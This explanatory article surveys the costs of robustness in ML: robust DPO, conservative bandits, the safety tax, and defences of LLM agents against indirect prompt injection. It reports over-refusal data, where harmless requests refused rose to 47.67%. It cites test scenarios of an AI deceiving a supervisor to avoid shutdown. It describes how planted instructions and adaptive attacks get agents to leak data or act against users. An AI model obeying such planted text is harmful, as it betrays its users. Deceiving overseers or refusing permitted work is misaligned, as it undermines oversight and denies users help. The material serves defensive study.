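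Robustness need not require much more data either. Sahu and Wells prove that, in favourable conditions, the squared error of their robust method shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. Non-robust training has the same rate. Earlier proofs for robust methods guaranteed only $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the new bound is 0.01 and the earlier one is 0.1, ignoring constants.

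### DPO that allows for unreliable preferences

Kim, Verma and colleagues argue that a builder controls which prompts and responses go into the data but can't remove the inconsistency in people's judgements. In October 2025 they published DPO-PRO, which treats only the preferences as uncertain. For each pair, it starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer the first response, and allows the true probability to lie anywhere between

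$$q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)} \quad\text{and}\quad q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Training uses whichever end of the range gives the current policy the higher loss. This takes one line of arithmetic per pair, so the method adds almost nothing to the computing cost.

With $\rho = 0.1$ and $q = 0.6$, the range runs from 0.445 to 0.755. It includes 0.5, so the safest choice is to treat the responses as equally good. With $q = 0.95$, the range starts at 0.881, and the target reward gap is 2.0 instead of 2.9. DPO-PRO therefore weakens strong preferences and discards weak ones, which lowers quality whenever the weak ones were right.

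The estimate $q$ has to come from repeated votes, an AI judge's probabilities, or a reward model's scores. If the data contain only one yes-or-no choice for each pair, $q$ is 0 or 1, the range has no width, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO.

The researchers tested the method on a public-health task that uses data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that sends preventive care messages to mothers. Health workers can make only a few live calls a week. The language model receives an instruction such as "prioritise midday calls" and writes a scoring rule for choosing whom to call. An AI judge then compares that rule's results with those of a rule from the training data. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the model's rule won. Dr. DPO is an earlier robust method.

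| Preferences used in training | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| 30% reversed | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

DPO-PRO lost 19.7 points with unaltered preferences and gained 18.9 with noisy ones. By these figures, it is worth using only if the builder thinks noise of this kind is at least as likely as not. The benefit may be less reliable than the table suggests, because DPO-PRO did far better with noisy preferences than with unaltered ones, which is hard to explain except by chance or a quirk of the test. The models' rules for midday calls show what DPO-PRO's caution amounts to. DPO's rule gave most weight to the slot from 10:30 to 12:30, while DPO-PRO's rule counted only 12:30 to 3:00.

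Results on UltraFeedback, a general set of 60,000 comparisons, were closer. A reward model judged how often each system's response beat the preferred response in the data:

| Preferences used in training | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, $\rho$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29.80% | 29.40% | 32.56% | 27.20% |
| 30% reversed | 28.23% | 29.14% | 27.76% | 27.04% |
| 60% reversed | 21.77% | 21.36% | 22.02% | 24.06% |

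Kim, Verma and colleagues write that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level, but both rivals beat it when 30% of preferences were reversed. When 60% are reversed, a response that people prefer 90% of the time appears to win only 42% of its comparisons. A method can do well on such data simply by learning less from it, so the 60% result is weak evidence of useful robustness.

### Caution while the system is still learning

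A system that keeps learning after launch has to show its comparisons to real users. A dueling bandit is a learner that repeatedly shows someone two options and receives only their preference between them. To learn quickly, it shows the pairs it is least sure about, and both options may be bad. In work published in October 2026, Deb and colleagues require the learner to stay close to a baseline, such as the recommendation system it is replacing.

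Deb and colleagues score each option by its chance of beating the best one available, so the best option scores 0.5. In every round, the better options in the pairs chosen so far must have a total score of at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's total. This definition uses only differences between options, which comparisons can reveal, while conservative methods for numerical rewards need to know how good each option is in absolute terms. Deb and colleagues prove that a learner using the safety test from one such method can lose a constant amount per round indefinitely.

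Their algorithm keeps a running credit. Suppose the baseline scores 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the required score is 0.38. A round that includes the baseline adds 0.02 to the credit. Trying two options whose rewards may be as much as 0.8 below the best has a guaranteed score of only 0.5 − 0.8/4 = 0.30, so it uses 0.08 of credit, which takes four baseline rounds to build up. As uncertainty falls, the possible shortfall shrinks, and once it is below 0.48, a trial no longer uses any credit.

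The algorithm can still learn in baseline rounds. Comparing the baseline with itself would produce a random answer, so the algorithm pairs it with the most informative option. This avoids the problem of the pessimistic shop in the previous section, which stopped collecting the data that could have corrected its error.

Deb and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 10,000 rounds in each of two settings. Regret here is the total over all rounds.

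| Setting | Baseline share required | Lowest average share, ordinary learner | Lowest average share, conservative learner | Regret of the conservative learner | Regret of always using the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is a weighted sum of features | 95% | 83.9% | 99.1% | 1.39 times the ordinary learner's | About 4.9 times |
| More general rewards | 98% | 86.2% | 101.4% | 2.69 times the ordinary learner's | About 6.6 times |

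The ordinary learner broke the requirement for roughly the first 100 rounds in one setting and the first 190 in the other. For weighted-sum rewards, Deb and colleagues prove that the extra regret has a ceiling independent of the number of rounds, so its share of the total shrinks as the system runs longer. The ceiling grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so halving the permitted shortfall $\alpha$ can quadruple it. With general rewards, the conservative learner matched or beat the ordinary one once $\alpha$ reached 0.05.

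The simulations used invented rewards and tuned versions of the algorithms that the proofs do not cover. The requirement also applies only to the better option in each pair, so a user may still see one very bad option.

### The safety tax

Developers use the same kinds of training to make language models refuse harmful requests, and this often lowers the models' general ability. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax or the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea back to adversarial training of image classifiers. It cites early evidence from Lin and colleagues, who found that RLHF lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they found was model merging, which combines the model's parameters from before and after RLHF.

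Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, define the tax formally. If $J(\theta_0)$ is average performance on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training and $J(\theta)$ the performance afterwards,

$$\text{tax} = \max\{0,\ J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\}.$$

This is the price of robustness relative to the model without safety training, except that a gain counts as zero. That model is a well-matched reference because both models have the same architecture and pretraining.

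The safety tax can be very large in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three public safety datasets. They measured general ability by average accuracy on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and safety by the share of safe responses to three sets of harmful requests.

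| Safety training | General ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

DirectRefusal, which contains short, fixed patterns of reasoning followed by a refusal, cut accuracy on 500 mathematics problems from 81.4% to 10.2%.

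Xie and colleagues suspected that the loss arises because other models or people wrote the safety examples, in a style unlike the model's own. They had the model restate each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, kept the original where the restatement was too long or drifted into commentary about the task, and trained on the resulting data. This recovered 30.2 points with DirectRefusal and 21.2 with R1-ACT but only 3.4 with STAR-1, and losses of 9 to 16 points remained. An unfamiliar style is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

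The model was less safe on a fourth set of harmful requests than its average safety score suggests. About 40% of its responses were still harmful after training on R1-ACT, with or without rewriting. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, so a developer can try a much smaller safety dataset before accepting a large loss.

Sun and colleagues' remedy, published in November 2026, works on the training updates. At each step, the program computes one gradient $g_s$ for the safety objective and another, $g_r$, for reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

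$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

If the safety gradient is $g_s = (3,-1)$ and the reasoning gradient is $g_r = (0,2)$, the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. The correction removes the part of the safety update that would harm reasoning and keeps the part that doesn't affect it. This protects reasoning only approximately, because each step has a finite size and small errors can accumulate. The method also trains on reasoning tasks alongside the safety data, and separately rewards the model for recognising harmful intent, avoiding harmful content, keeping its reasoning consistent with its answer, and giving useful alternatives.

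| Model size | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.94% | 47.39% | 30.98% | 82.66% |
| 7 billion | 65.50% | 64.82% | 44.03% | 92.80% |
| 14 billion | 73.35% | 73.84% | 65.80% | 94.28% |

These changes in general ability are too small to distinguish from no change. One of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer on it moves the five-test average by 0.67 points. A model with 671 billion parameters fell from 86.63% to 85.29% accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

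The gradient correction accounts for only part of this result. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower in mathematics and 1.2 lower in coding. Standard methods also reduced general ability much less in Sun and colleagues' tests than in Xie and colleagues'. Training on STAR-1, for example, lowered it by 4.0 points rather than 17.1. The two studies used different base models, tests and training settings, so the loss measured on one model is a poor predictor of the loss on another.

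Accuracy on reasoning tests also doesn't measure the drawback most visible to users, which is refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67% of such requests before safety training and 47.67% after training with Sun and colleagues' method. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced refusals to 22.33%, but it also lowered safety on two test sets from 98.99% to 96.05%. Even with this refusal rate, the resulting model has almost no tax by the formal definition.

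Developers can also shape a model's behavior during pretraining, before the safety stage. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. They tested the models on multiple-choice scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action, such as deceiving a supervisor to avoid being shut down. Adding the synthetic documents lowered the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios from sources the documents did not cover. Removing text about AI from the training data instead lowered the share only from 45% to 31%.

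The difference persisted after both models received identical fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. The extra documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 points. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, although it is about the same as the loss from STAR-1 in Sun and colleagues' tests. The scenarios measure which action a model selects from a list, which may differ from what it would do on a long task with real tools. Adding the documents only during the final tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so a developer can try the method on an existing base model instead of training a new one.

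## Guarding language-model agents against planted instructions

A language model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still follow harmful instructions from another source. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read email, search the web, edit files or send payments. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to call next, often for many steps. The results can include text written by strangers, such as a supplier's invoice or a customer's review, where a third party can plant instructions for the agent to find. This attack is called indirect prompt injection.

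Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, explains that language-model agents are vulnerable to planted instructions because the user's request and the contents of retrieved documents arrive in a single stream, with no structural mark to separate them. An agent that follows planted instructions may send data to a stranger and still finish the user's task, so the user notices nothing. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can write text that the agent will read but cannot change the user's request, the model or the defence.

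### Completed tasks and successful attacks

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, a benchmark for defences of this kind, use three measures:

- benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack
- utility under attack, the share of the user's tasks that it completes when planted text is present
- attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted

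Benign utility is the agent's nominal performance, and the price of robustness is how far it falls when a developer switches the defence on.

Utility under attack matters because a defence that stops an attacker can also stop the user's work. When no text was planted, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 60.0% of tasks with a filter called PromptGuard2 and 53.3% without one. When planted text was present, it completed 20.8% with the filter and 55.5% without it. PromptGuard2 discards a whole document if it detects an injection, often losing information the agent needed, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the work would have succeeded.

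Scoring errors can be larger than the effects being studied. Shaw audited a test program that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was after, even if the user's task also required that tool. Under this rule, 21.7% of attacks succeeded. When Shaw checked what the agents had done with the tool in the same runs, the rate was 1.2%. The program also counted tasks as wrongly blocked by the defence when they had failed for other reasons, such as a missing file, which raised the apparent share of wrongly blocked tasks from 6.7% to 10.3%. Scoring the undefended agent the same way catches this second error, since an agent with no defence cannot wrongly block anything.

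### Filters that delete suspicious text

A filter is a model, often a small classifier, that checks each tool result before the agent reads it and deletes whatever looks like a planted instruction. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model. The test used 57 ordinary tasks in banking, workplace messaging and travel from AgentDojo, an older benchmark. The filter reduced the agent's completion rate from 89.5% to 54.4%, or from 51 tasks to 31.

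The filter added little protection in return. A fixed set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against the undefended model, and PIGuard reduced that to zero. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure still succeeded 8.2% of the time with the filter in place. Whether a smaller risk justifies the lost work depends on how often attacks occur, which the next section discusses.

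The loss also varied widely between domains. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, another model in the same family, the agent still completed all 16 banking tasks with PIGuard, but in travel, completion fell from 16 out of 20 tasks to one. A developer who tested the filter only on banking would have missed this loss.

Filters reduce task completion because outside text often contains instructions that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. Every task in AgentDyn includes at least one such instruction, and GPT-4o's completion rate on these tasks fell from 53.3% to 10.0% with PIGuard and to zero with another filter, ProtectAI. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on where it appears and what the user asked for. Ma and colleagues had PIGuard score each sentence separately, which leaves out most of that context.

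DataFilter, a language model that reads the user's request alongside the document, avoids most of the loss. Across five agents, the change in ordinary task completion ranged from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 5.3. DataFilter was much less secure against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 33.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 12.6% for fixed attacks.

### Limits on what the agent may do

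A developer can restrict the agent's actions so that obeying planted instructions does little harm, instead of trying to detect them. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which can't call tools, extracts information from outside documents. The documents can supply values to the program but cannot add steps to it. DRIFT also plans at the start but lets a checker approve some departures from the plan. Progent keeps a list of permitted tool calls and updates it during the task.

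A plan made at the start fails when the task changes midway, for example when a website emails a login code and the plan did not include opening the mailbox. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, compared with all 60 in AgentDyn. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed 30.0% of tasks with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. Progent looks far better on AgentDojo, the older benchmark, where it lowered task completion by between 3.5 and 10.6 points across Ma and colleagues' five agents.

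*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) limits combinations of actions as well as single ones. An agent may have permission both to read confidential documents and to send external email, but a gateway outside the model blocks the email if the agent has already read the documents. The gateway also blocks actions unrelated to the declared task and requires approval for high-impact actions.

Muruaga measured the drop in task completion with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of a user task with a planted instruction, repeating the test three times. In strict mode, which refuses anything that needs approval, the agent's completion rate fell by 13.9 points. In interactive mode, which simulates a person granting those approvals, it fell by 8.6 points. The strict-mode drop was largest for banking tasks, at 18.8 points, and smallest for travel tasks, at 4.0. Planted text was present throughout, so these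 figures are losses in utility under attack, and the loss on attack-free tasks could differ.

To test the protection, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's run, so the model's own resistance could not affect the result. The test covered 609 cases with a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The gateway stopped every attempt to leak data, while 75% to 100% of these attempts had succeeded without it, depending on the domain. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes, such as altered calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

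The result depends on someone listing the forbidden combinations correctly. Each domain needed between three and nine forbidden pairs, plus some longer sequences. On another benchmark, leaving out one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Muruaga also tried 23 adaptive attacks, but he designed them himself.

ROPE, another scheme, checks where a sensitive value came from. For example, it blocks a payment if the account number came from an outside document and not from the user. Among the action limits, it has the best record on tasks that change midway. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without, and adaptive attacks against ROPE succeeded 2.9% of the time. With Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, ROPE lowered completion from 36.7% to 25.0%. Four of the researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE, so an independent test would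 be useful.

### A check before each tool call

A step check judges every action just before it happens. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to do this from the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed call. Some runs in the training data share the same history and differ only from the risky step onwards. Others use the same tools harmlessly, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat every payment as dangerous.

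After a first round of training, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe actions correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning that gives more weight to whichever kind of action the guard currently judges less accurately. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised task completion by 5.4 points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while raising attack success by only 0.3 points on each.

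| Benchmark | Ordinary tasks completed, no guard | With StepGuard | Attack success, no guard | With StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 89.7% | 90.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% |
| AgentDyn | 73.3% | 66.7% | 21.2% | 9.3% |
| AgentHarm | 70.9% | 52.8% | 22.8 | 3.4 |

The AgentHarm figures in the last two columns are scores for malicious actions, not attack success rates. Zheng and colleagues report an average loss of 2.8 points, but that excludes AgentHarm, where the agent lost 18.1. Each check takes about 0.6 seconds, which adds up to 7% of the time an AgentDojo task takes. They did not test adaptive attackers, so the low attack figures may not hold against them.

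The older way to check each step is to ask the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who have to approve many of the coding agent's actions stop paying attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the requests. Muruaga's interactive mode assumes that people consider an action before approving it, and this figure suggests that often they may not.

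Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than those who approve actions manually. This figure does not compare auto mode with an unguarded agent, and the teams that chose auto mode may differ from the rest. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* reports Anthropic's error rates on fixed test sets. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests, and it missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks. With 0.4% of requests wrongly blocked, an agent that makes 100 calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent.

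A check can also block legitimate work without any measured gain in security. Shaw put a second model in front of GPT-5.6 Terra to judge each call. Without the judge, the agent fell for one of 43 attacks. Adding the judge brought no improvement and raised the share of harmless tasks wrongly blocked to 11.5%. With so few attacks, the test could not have detected a small benefit.

### Reminders and resistant models

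The simplest defence is a sentence telling the agent not to follow instructions in the text it is about to read. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models in 41,824 attack runs, found that stronger instructions to the agent worked better than any other single defence it evaluated, but their effect on completed tasks varied between models. It also found that more capable models were not necessarily more robust.

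In Ma and colleagues' results, the benefit of a reminder varied by model. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, it cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 16.5% to 5.9% without reducing success on ordinary tasks. PIGuard was less effective against the attacks and lowered ordinary-task success by 44 points. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the reminder also didn't reduce ordinary-task success, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 29.6% of the time.

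Developers can instead train the model itself to resist, though safety training can reduce general ability, as the previous section described. Meta SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 trained this way, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 10.0% for the original. A gain this large probably has more to do with how well each version handles tools than with security. Attack success fell only from 11.9% to 9.0%.

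Anthropic has reported much lower rates for agents that use a web browser. According to company figures from May 2026 cited by VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. These figures do not measure how many harmless tasks the safeguards interrupt.

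### Why fixed attacks overstate the protection

A filter can score well on a fixed set of attacks by recognising their wording. The attacker in AutoDojo rewrites its text over six rounds, learning only whether each version worked. The table gives Ma and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-v4-Flash on AgentDojo, in per cent:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
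|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 22.6 | 16.5 |
| Reminder | 89.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| DataFilter | 91.2 | 2.3 | 14.7 |
| PIGuard | 45.6 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| Progent | 78.9 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| DRIFT | 59.6 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| CaMeL | 38.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

DataFilter caused no lost work and held the success rate of fixed attacks to 2.3%, but it offered little protection against adaptive attacks. The adaptive figure is sometimes lower than the fixed one because AutoDojo must always produce new text, even where the old text worked better. A real attacker would use whichever succeeded more, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of risk. By that measure, PIGuard cut attack success by about half (from 22.6% to 10.5%), although it appears to remove the threat entirely if only the fixed attacks are counted.

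The action limits held up better because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Rewording an instruction does not help the attacker if the limits forbid the requested action.

Even these adaptive figures are probably too low. Doubling the number of rounds raised the attack success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini from 28.0% to 30.8%. Ma and colleagues also cite Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had full knowledge of the defence and ample resources, and defeated most filters and prompt-based defences more than 90% of the time.

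A low attack success rate can also be due to the model rather than the defence. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the best-known attack wording. Only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to it would appear nearly perfect.

Most benchmarks also give the attacker one try per case. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 38%, so some targets must be much weaker than others. The 15-attempt rate was 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the model on which one of Shaw's 43 attacks succeeded, and lowest for Opus 5, at 2.0%.

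Adaptive tests also show which tasks are most vulnerable. When PIGuard protected GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attacks never succeeded on any kind of task. The adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out the action and its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list", though there were only 24 such cases. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success on the same agent below 11% for every kind of request. For many open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT did so by allowing the agent only to read, which presumably prevented it from completing them.

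## Deciding whether the protection is worth its cost

A robust system usually does slightly worse in ordinary cases to avoid a larger loss in rare bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the bad cases happen and how much damage they do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, express this comparison as an equation for attacks on classifiers. They conclude that most companies do not need a robust model yet.

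### The break-even attack rate

Let $A$ be the standard model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that attackers have altered. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and an error on an attacked input costs $c_a$. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. The two models then have the same expected cost when

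$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to $z = Ap$. With a standard model that is 95% accurate and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 points. With unequal costs, the largest tolerable loss is

$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p},$$

which is 8.7 points if an attacked error costs ten times as much. (The paper's own simplified formula for unequal costs appears to lack a factor of $z$, so it gives different answers.)

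The assumption about the robust model is too generous. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's tables is right on only 75.28% of images under attack, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best standard model. Raff and colleagues do not make the following calculation, which combines their model with Bunzel's figures. If the robust model is right on a share $R$ of attacked inputs, the tolerable loss becomes

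$$z = \frac{c_a}{c_n}\times\frac{p}{1-p}\times R.$$

With $z = 5.9$ points and $R = 75.28\%$, the robust model breaks even when attackers alter about 7.3% of inputs. If an error on an altered input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even rate falls to 0.78%. For example, if attackers alter 100 of every 10,000 inputs, the robust model makes about 584 extra errors on the other 9,900 and prevents about 75 on the altered ones. It is worse overall if all errors are equally harmful, but better if errors on altered inputs are ten times as harmful, because preventing those 75 is then equivalent to preventing about 753 ordinary errors.

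The strength of the expected attack also matters a great deal. The same formula applies to the WideResNet-28-10 models that Hou and Liu trained for different attack sizes, if $R$ is replaced by the gain in accuracy over the standard model under the same attack:

| Largest change in training and attack | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy gained under attack (points) | Break-even attack share, equal costs | Attacked error costs 10 times as much | Attacked error costs 100 times as much |
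|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.70 | 60.48 | 1.1% | 0.12% | 0.012% |
| 2/255 | 2.15 | 75.52 | 2.8% | 0.28% | 0.028% |
| 4/255 | 4.46 | 63.09 | 6.6% | 0.70% | 0.071% |
| 8/255 | 8.97 | 37.51 | 19.3% | 2.3% | 0.24% |

Protection against very small changes is worthwhile even when attacks are fairly rare, but attackers can make larger changes. Against changes of 8/255, the model trained at 1/255 is right only 7.42% of the time, and its break-even share at equal costs rises from 1.1% to 8.6%.

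The same reasoning applies to other kinds of robustness. By offering secured loans instead of full loans, the bank gives up €16 per applicant in ordinary times and gains €28 in a downturn, so secured loans have the higher expected return if the chance of a downturn is above 16/44, or 36%. For language-model agents, the PIGuard filter on DeepSeek-v4-Flash lowered the task completion rate by 44 percentage points and the attack success rate by 12. If one task in 100 contained planted text, a successful attack would have to do about 360 times as much harm as a failed task to justify the filter.

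Building the robust model costs money too. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to over 1,000 times the computation of standard training, though the ten-step method described earlier needs only about eleven times as much for each pass through the data. If the extra spending per prediction is $D$ and both kinds of error cost the same, they find that the robust model is worth its cost only when each error costs at least $D/(Ap - z)$. For their 95% accurate model with a 1% attack rate, if the robust version loses 0.5 points of accuracy and costs an extra $450,000 over ten million predictions, each error must cost at least $10. If it loses 0.9 points, each error must cost at least $90.

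*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also counts slower responses, energy use and monitoring as costs, and divides the gain in robustness by the total cost. A builder can use this ratio to rank defences, but not to decide whether the best one is worth having, because it leaves out how often attacks occur.

### The case that most companies need no robust model

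Raff and colleagues argue that $p$ is low for most companies. They sort attacks by aim and by how much the attacker knows. They consider poisoning (tampering with the training data) unrealistic, partly because companies can check who labels their data and return to an older copy. They regard extracting private data from a model as a real threat, but one that companies can address with differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records. They also dismiss most attacks that require full knowledge of the model, because anyone with that much access has easier options. For instance, someone who could secretly alter a hospital's scans could edit the patient's record instead.

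That leaves evasion, in which an attacker with little or partial knowledge alters an input. Such attacks are harder than laboratory results suggest. In one study that Raff and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time when the attacker had to guess details of the model, compared with 100% when the attacker knew everything.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known cases and considered robust learning one of the few workable remedies in only one of them. That case involved an anti-virus product that anyone could buy and take apart, and attackers learned which harmless-looking text to add to malicious files. In another case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million. The researchers recommend registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys instead of building a more robust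 face recogniser.

They make exceptions for governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models become part of other companies' software. They also expect attacks on the model to eventually become the easiest way in as companies improve their ordinary security, and therefore recommend that every company include robustness in its long-term plans.

The weakest part of the argument is the attack rate. The paper puts $p$ at roughly zero in five of its nine combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge, and at "low" or "medium" in the other four. These values are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Much of the evidence is also older than the publication date suggests, because Raff and colleagues released a first version with the same title (2023) two years earlier. None of their eight cases involves an agent that reads text written by strangers. An attacker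 can try planting instructions in such text without any access to the model.

### Attack rates respond to weakness

The break-even formula treats $p$ as a fixed number, but attackers choose whom to attack. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models money launderers who watch which accounts the authorities freeze, work out the detection threshold, and then split their transfers, change their timing or use other accounts, each at some cost. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves, in a similar model, that the worst case a defender should plan for is the attacker's best choice given what attacks cost. A defender can therefore set the size of the uncertainty set by estimating the attacker's budget.

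Suppose a fraudster earns €500 from a successful attack and spends €200 on each attempt. If every attack succeeds against a standard model, each attempt makes a €300 profit. If only a quarter succeed against a robust model, each attempt loses €75 on average, so the fraudster gives up. The bank now sees no attacks and may decide it doesn't need the robust model, but removing it would bring the attacks back. The bank should therefore set $p$ to the attack rate an unprotected model would face once attackers had learned its weaknesses, which may be much higher than the rate the bank has observed. If the protection deters every attack, $R$ is effectively 1, and the break-even share for Bunzel's top model falls from 7.3% to 5.6%.

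The formula also works badly for catastrophic losses. If an attacked error costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the same model breaks even at about one attack in 12,800 inputs, a rate that few companies could estimate. Because the formula averages losses, it counts one loss that would bankrupt the company the same as many small, survivable losses with the same total. A company facing such a loss should decide how large a loss it can bear, then choose the cheapest system that stays within that limit.

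### Changing the process instead of the model

A robust model doesn't always raise the cost of an attack. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) measures the minimum cost of changing a phishing site to get it past a detector. The median was 2 units for both a logistic regression and a random forest, because both relied on features that attackers could change at low cost. Blocking the lowest-cost changes made some sites impossible to disguise. A builder may therefore gain more by removing or verifying the vulnerable features than by retraining the model.

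Raff and colleagues recommend several other safeguards that take users' time and staff effort but need not reduce the model's accuracy. A company can require a credit card or a security key to use the system, which makes each attempt at an attack more expensive. It can add simple hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that an attack that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. It can also cryptographically sign each training example and label to reveal later tampering.

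They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on $p$, the share of inputs that attackers alter. If reviewers find no attacks in 40 random cases, the company can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 7.3%, the break-even share at equal costs. Ruling out 0.78%, the break-even share at ten times the cost, takes about 385 cases with no attacks found. The reviewers must be able to recognise an attack, and the result applies only to the period sampled.

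A lender can also adjust its threshold for approving loans. Baviskar found that the cheapest threshold rose when attackers altered the inputs to a credit model. Even at the new threshold, the lender lost more than before the attack, so adjusting it is only a partial remedy.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

A system can also detect altered inputs and reject them instead of making a decision. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) lists this as an alternative to robust training. Rejected cases still need a decision, usually from a person.

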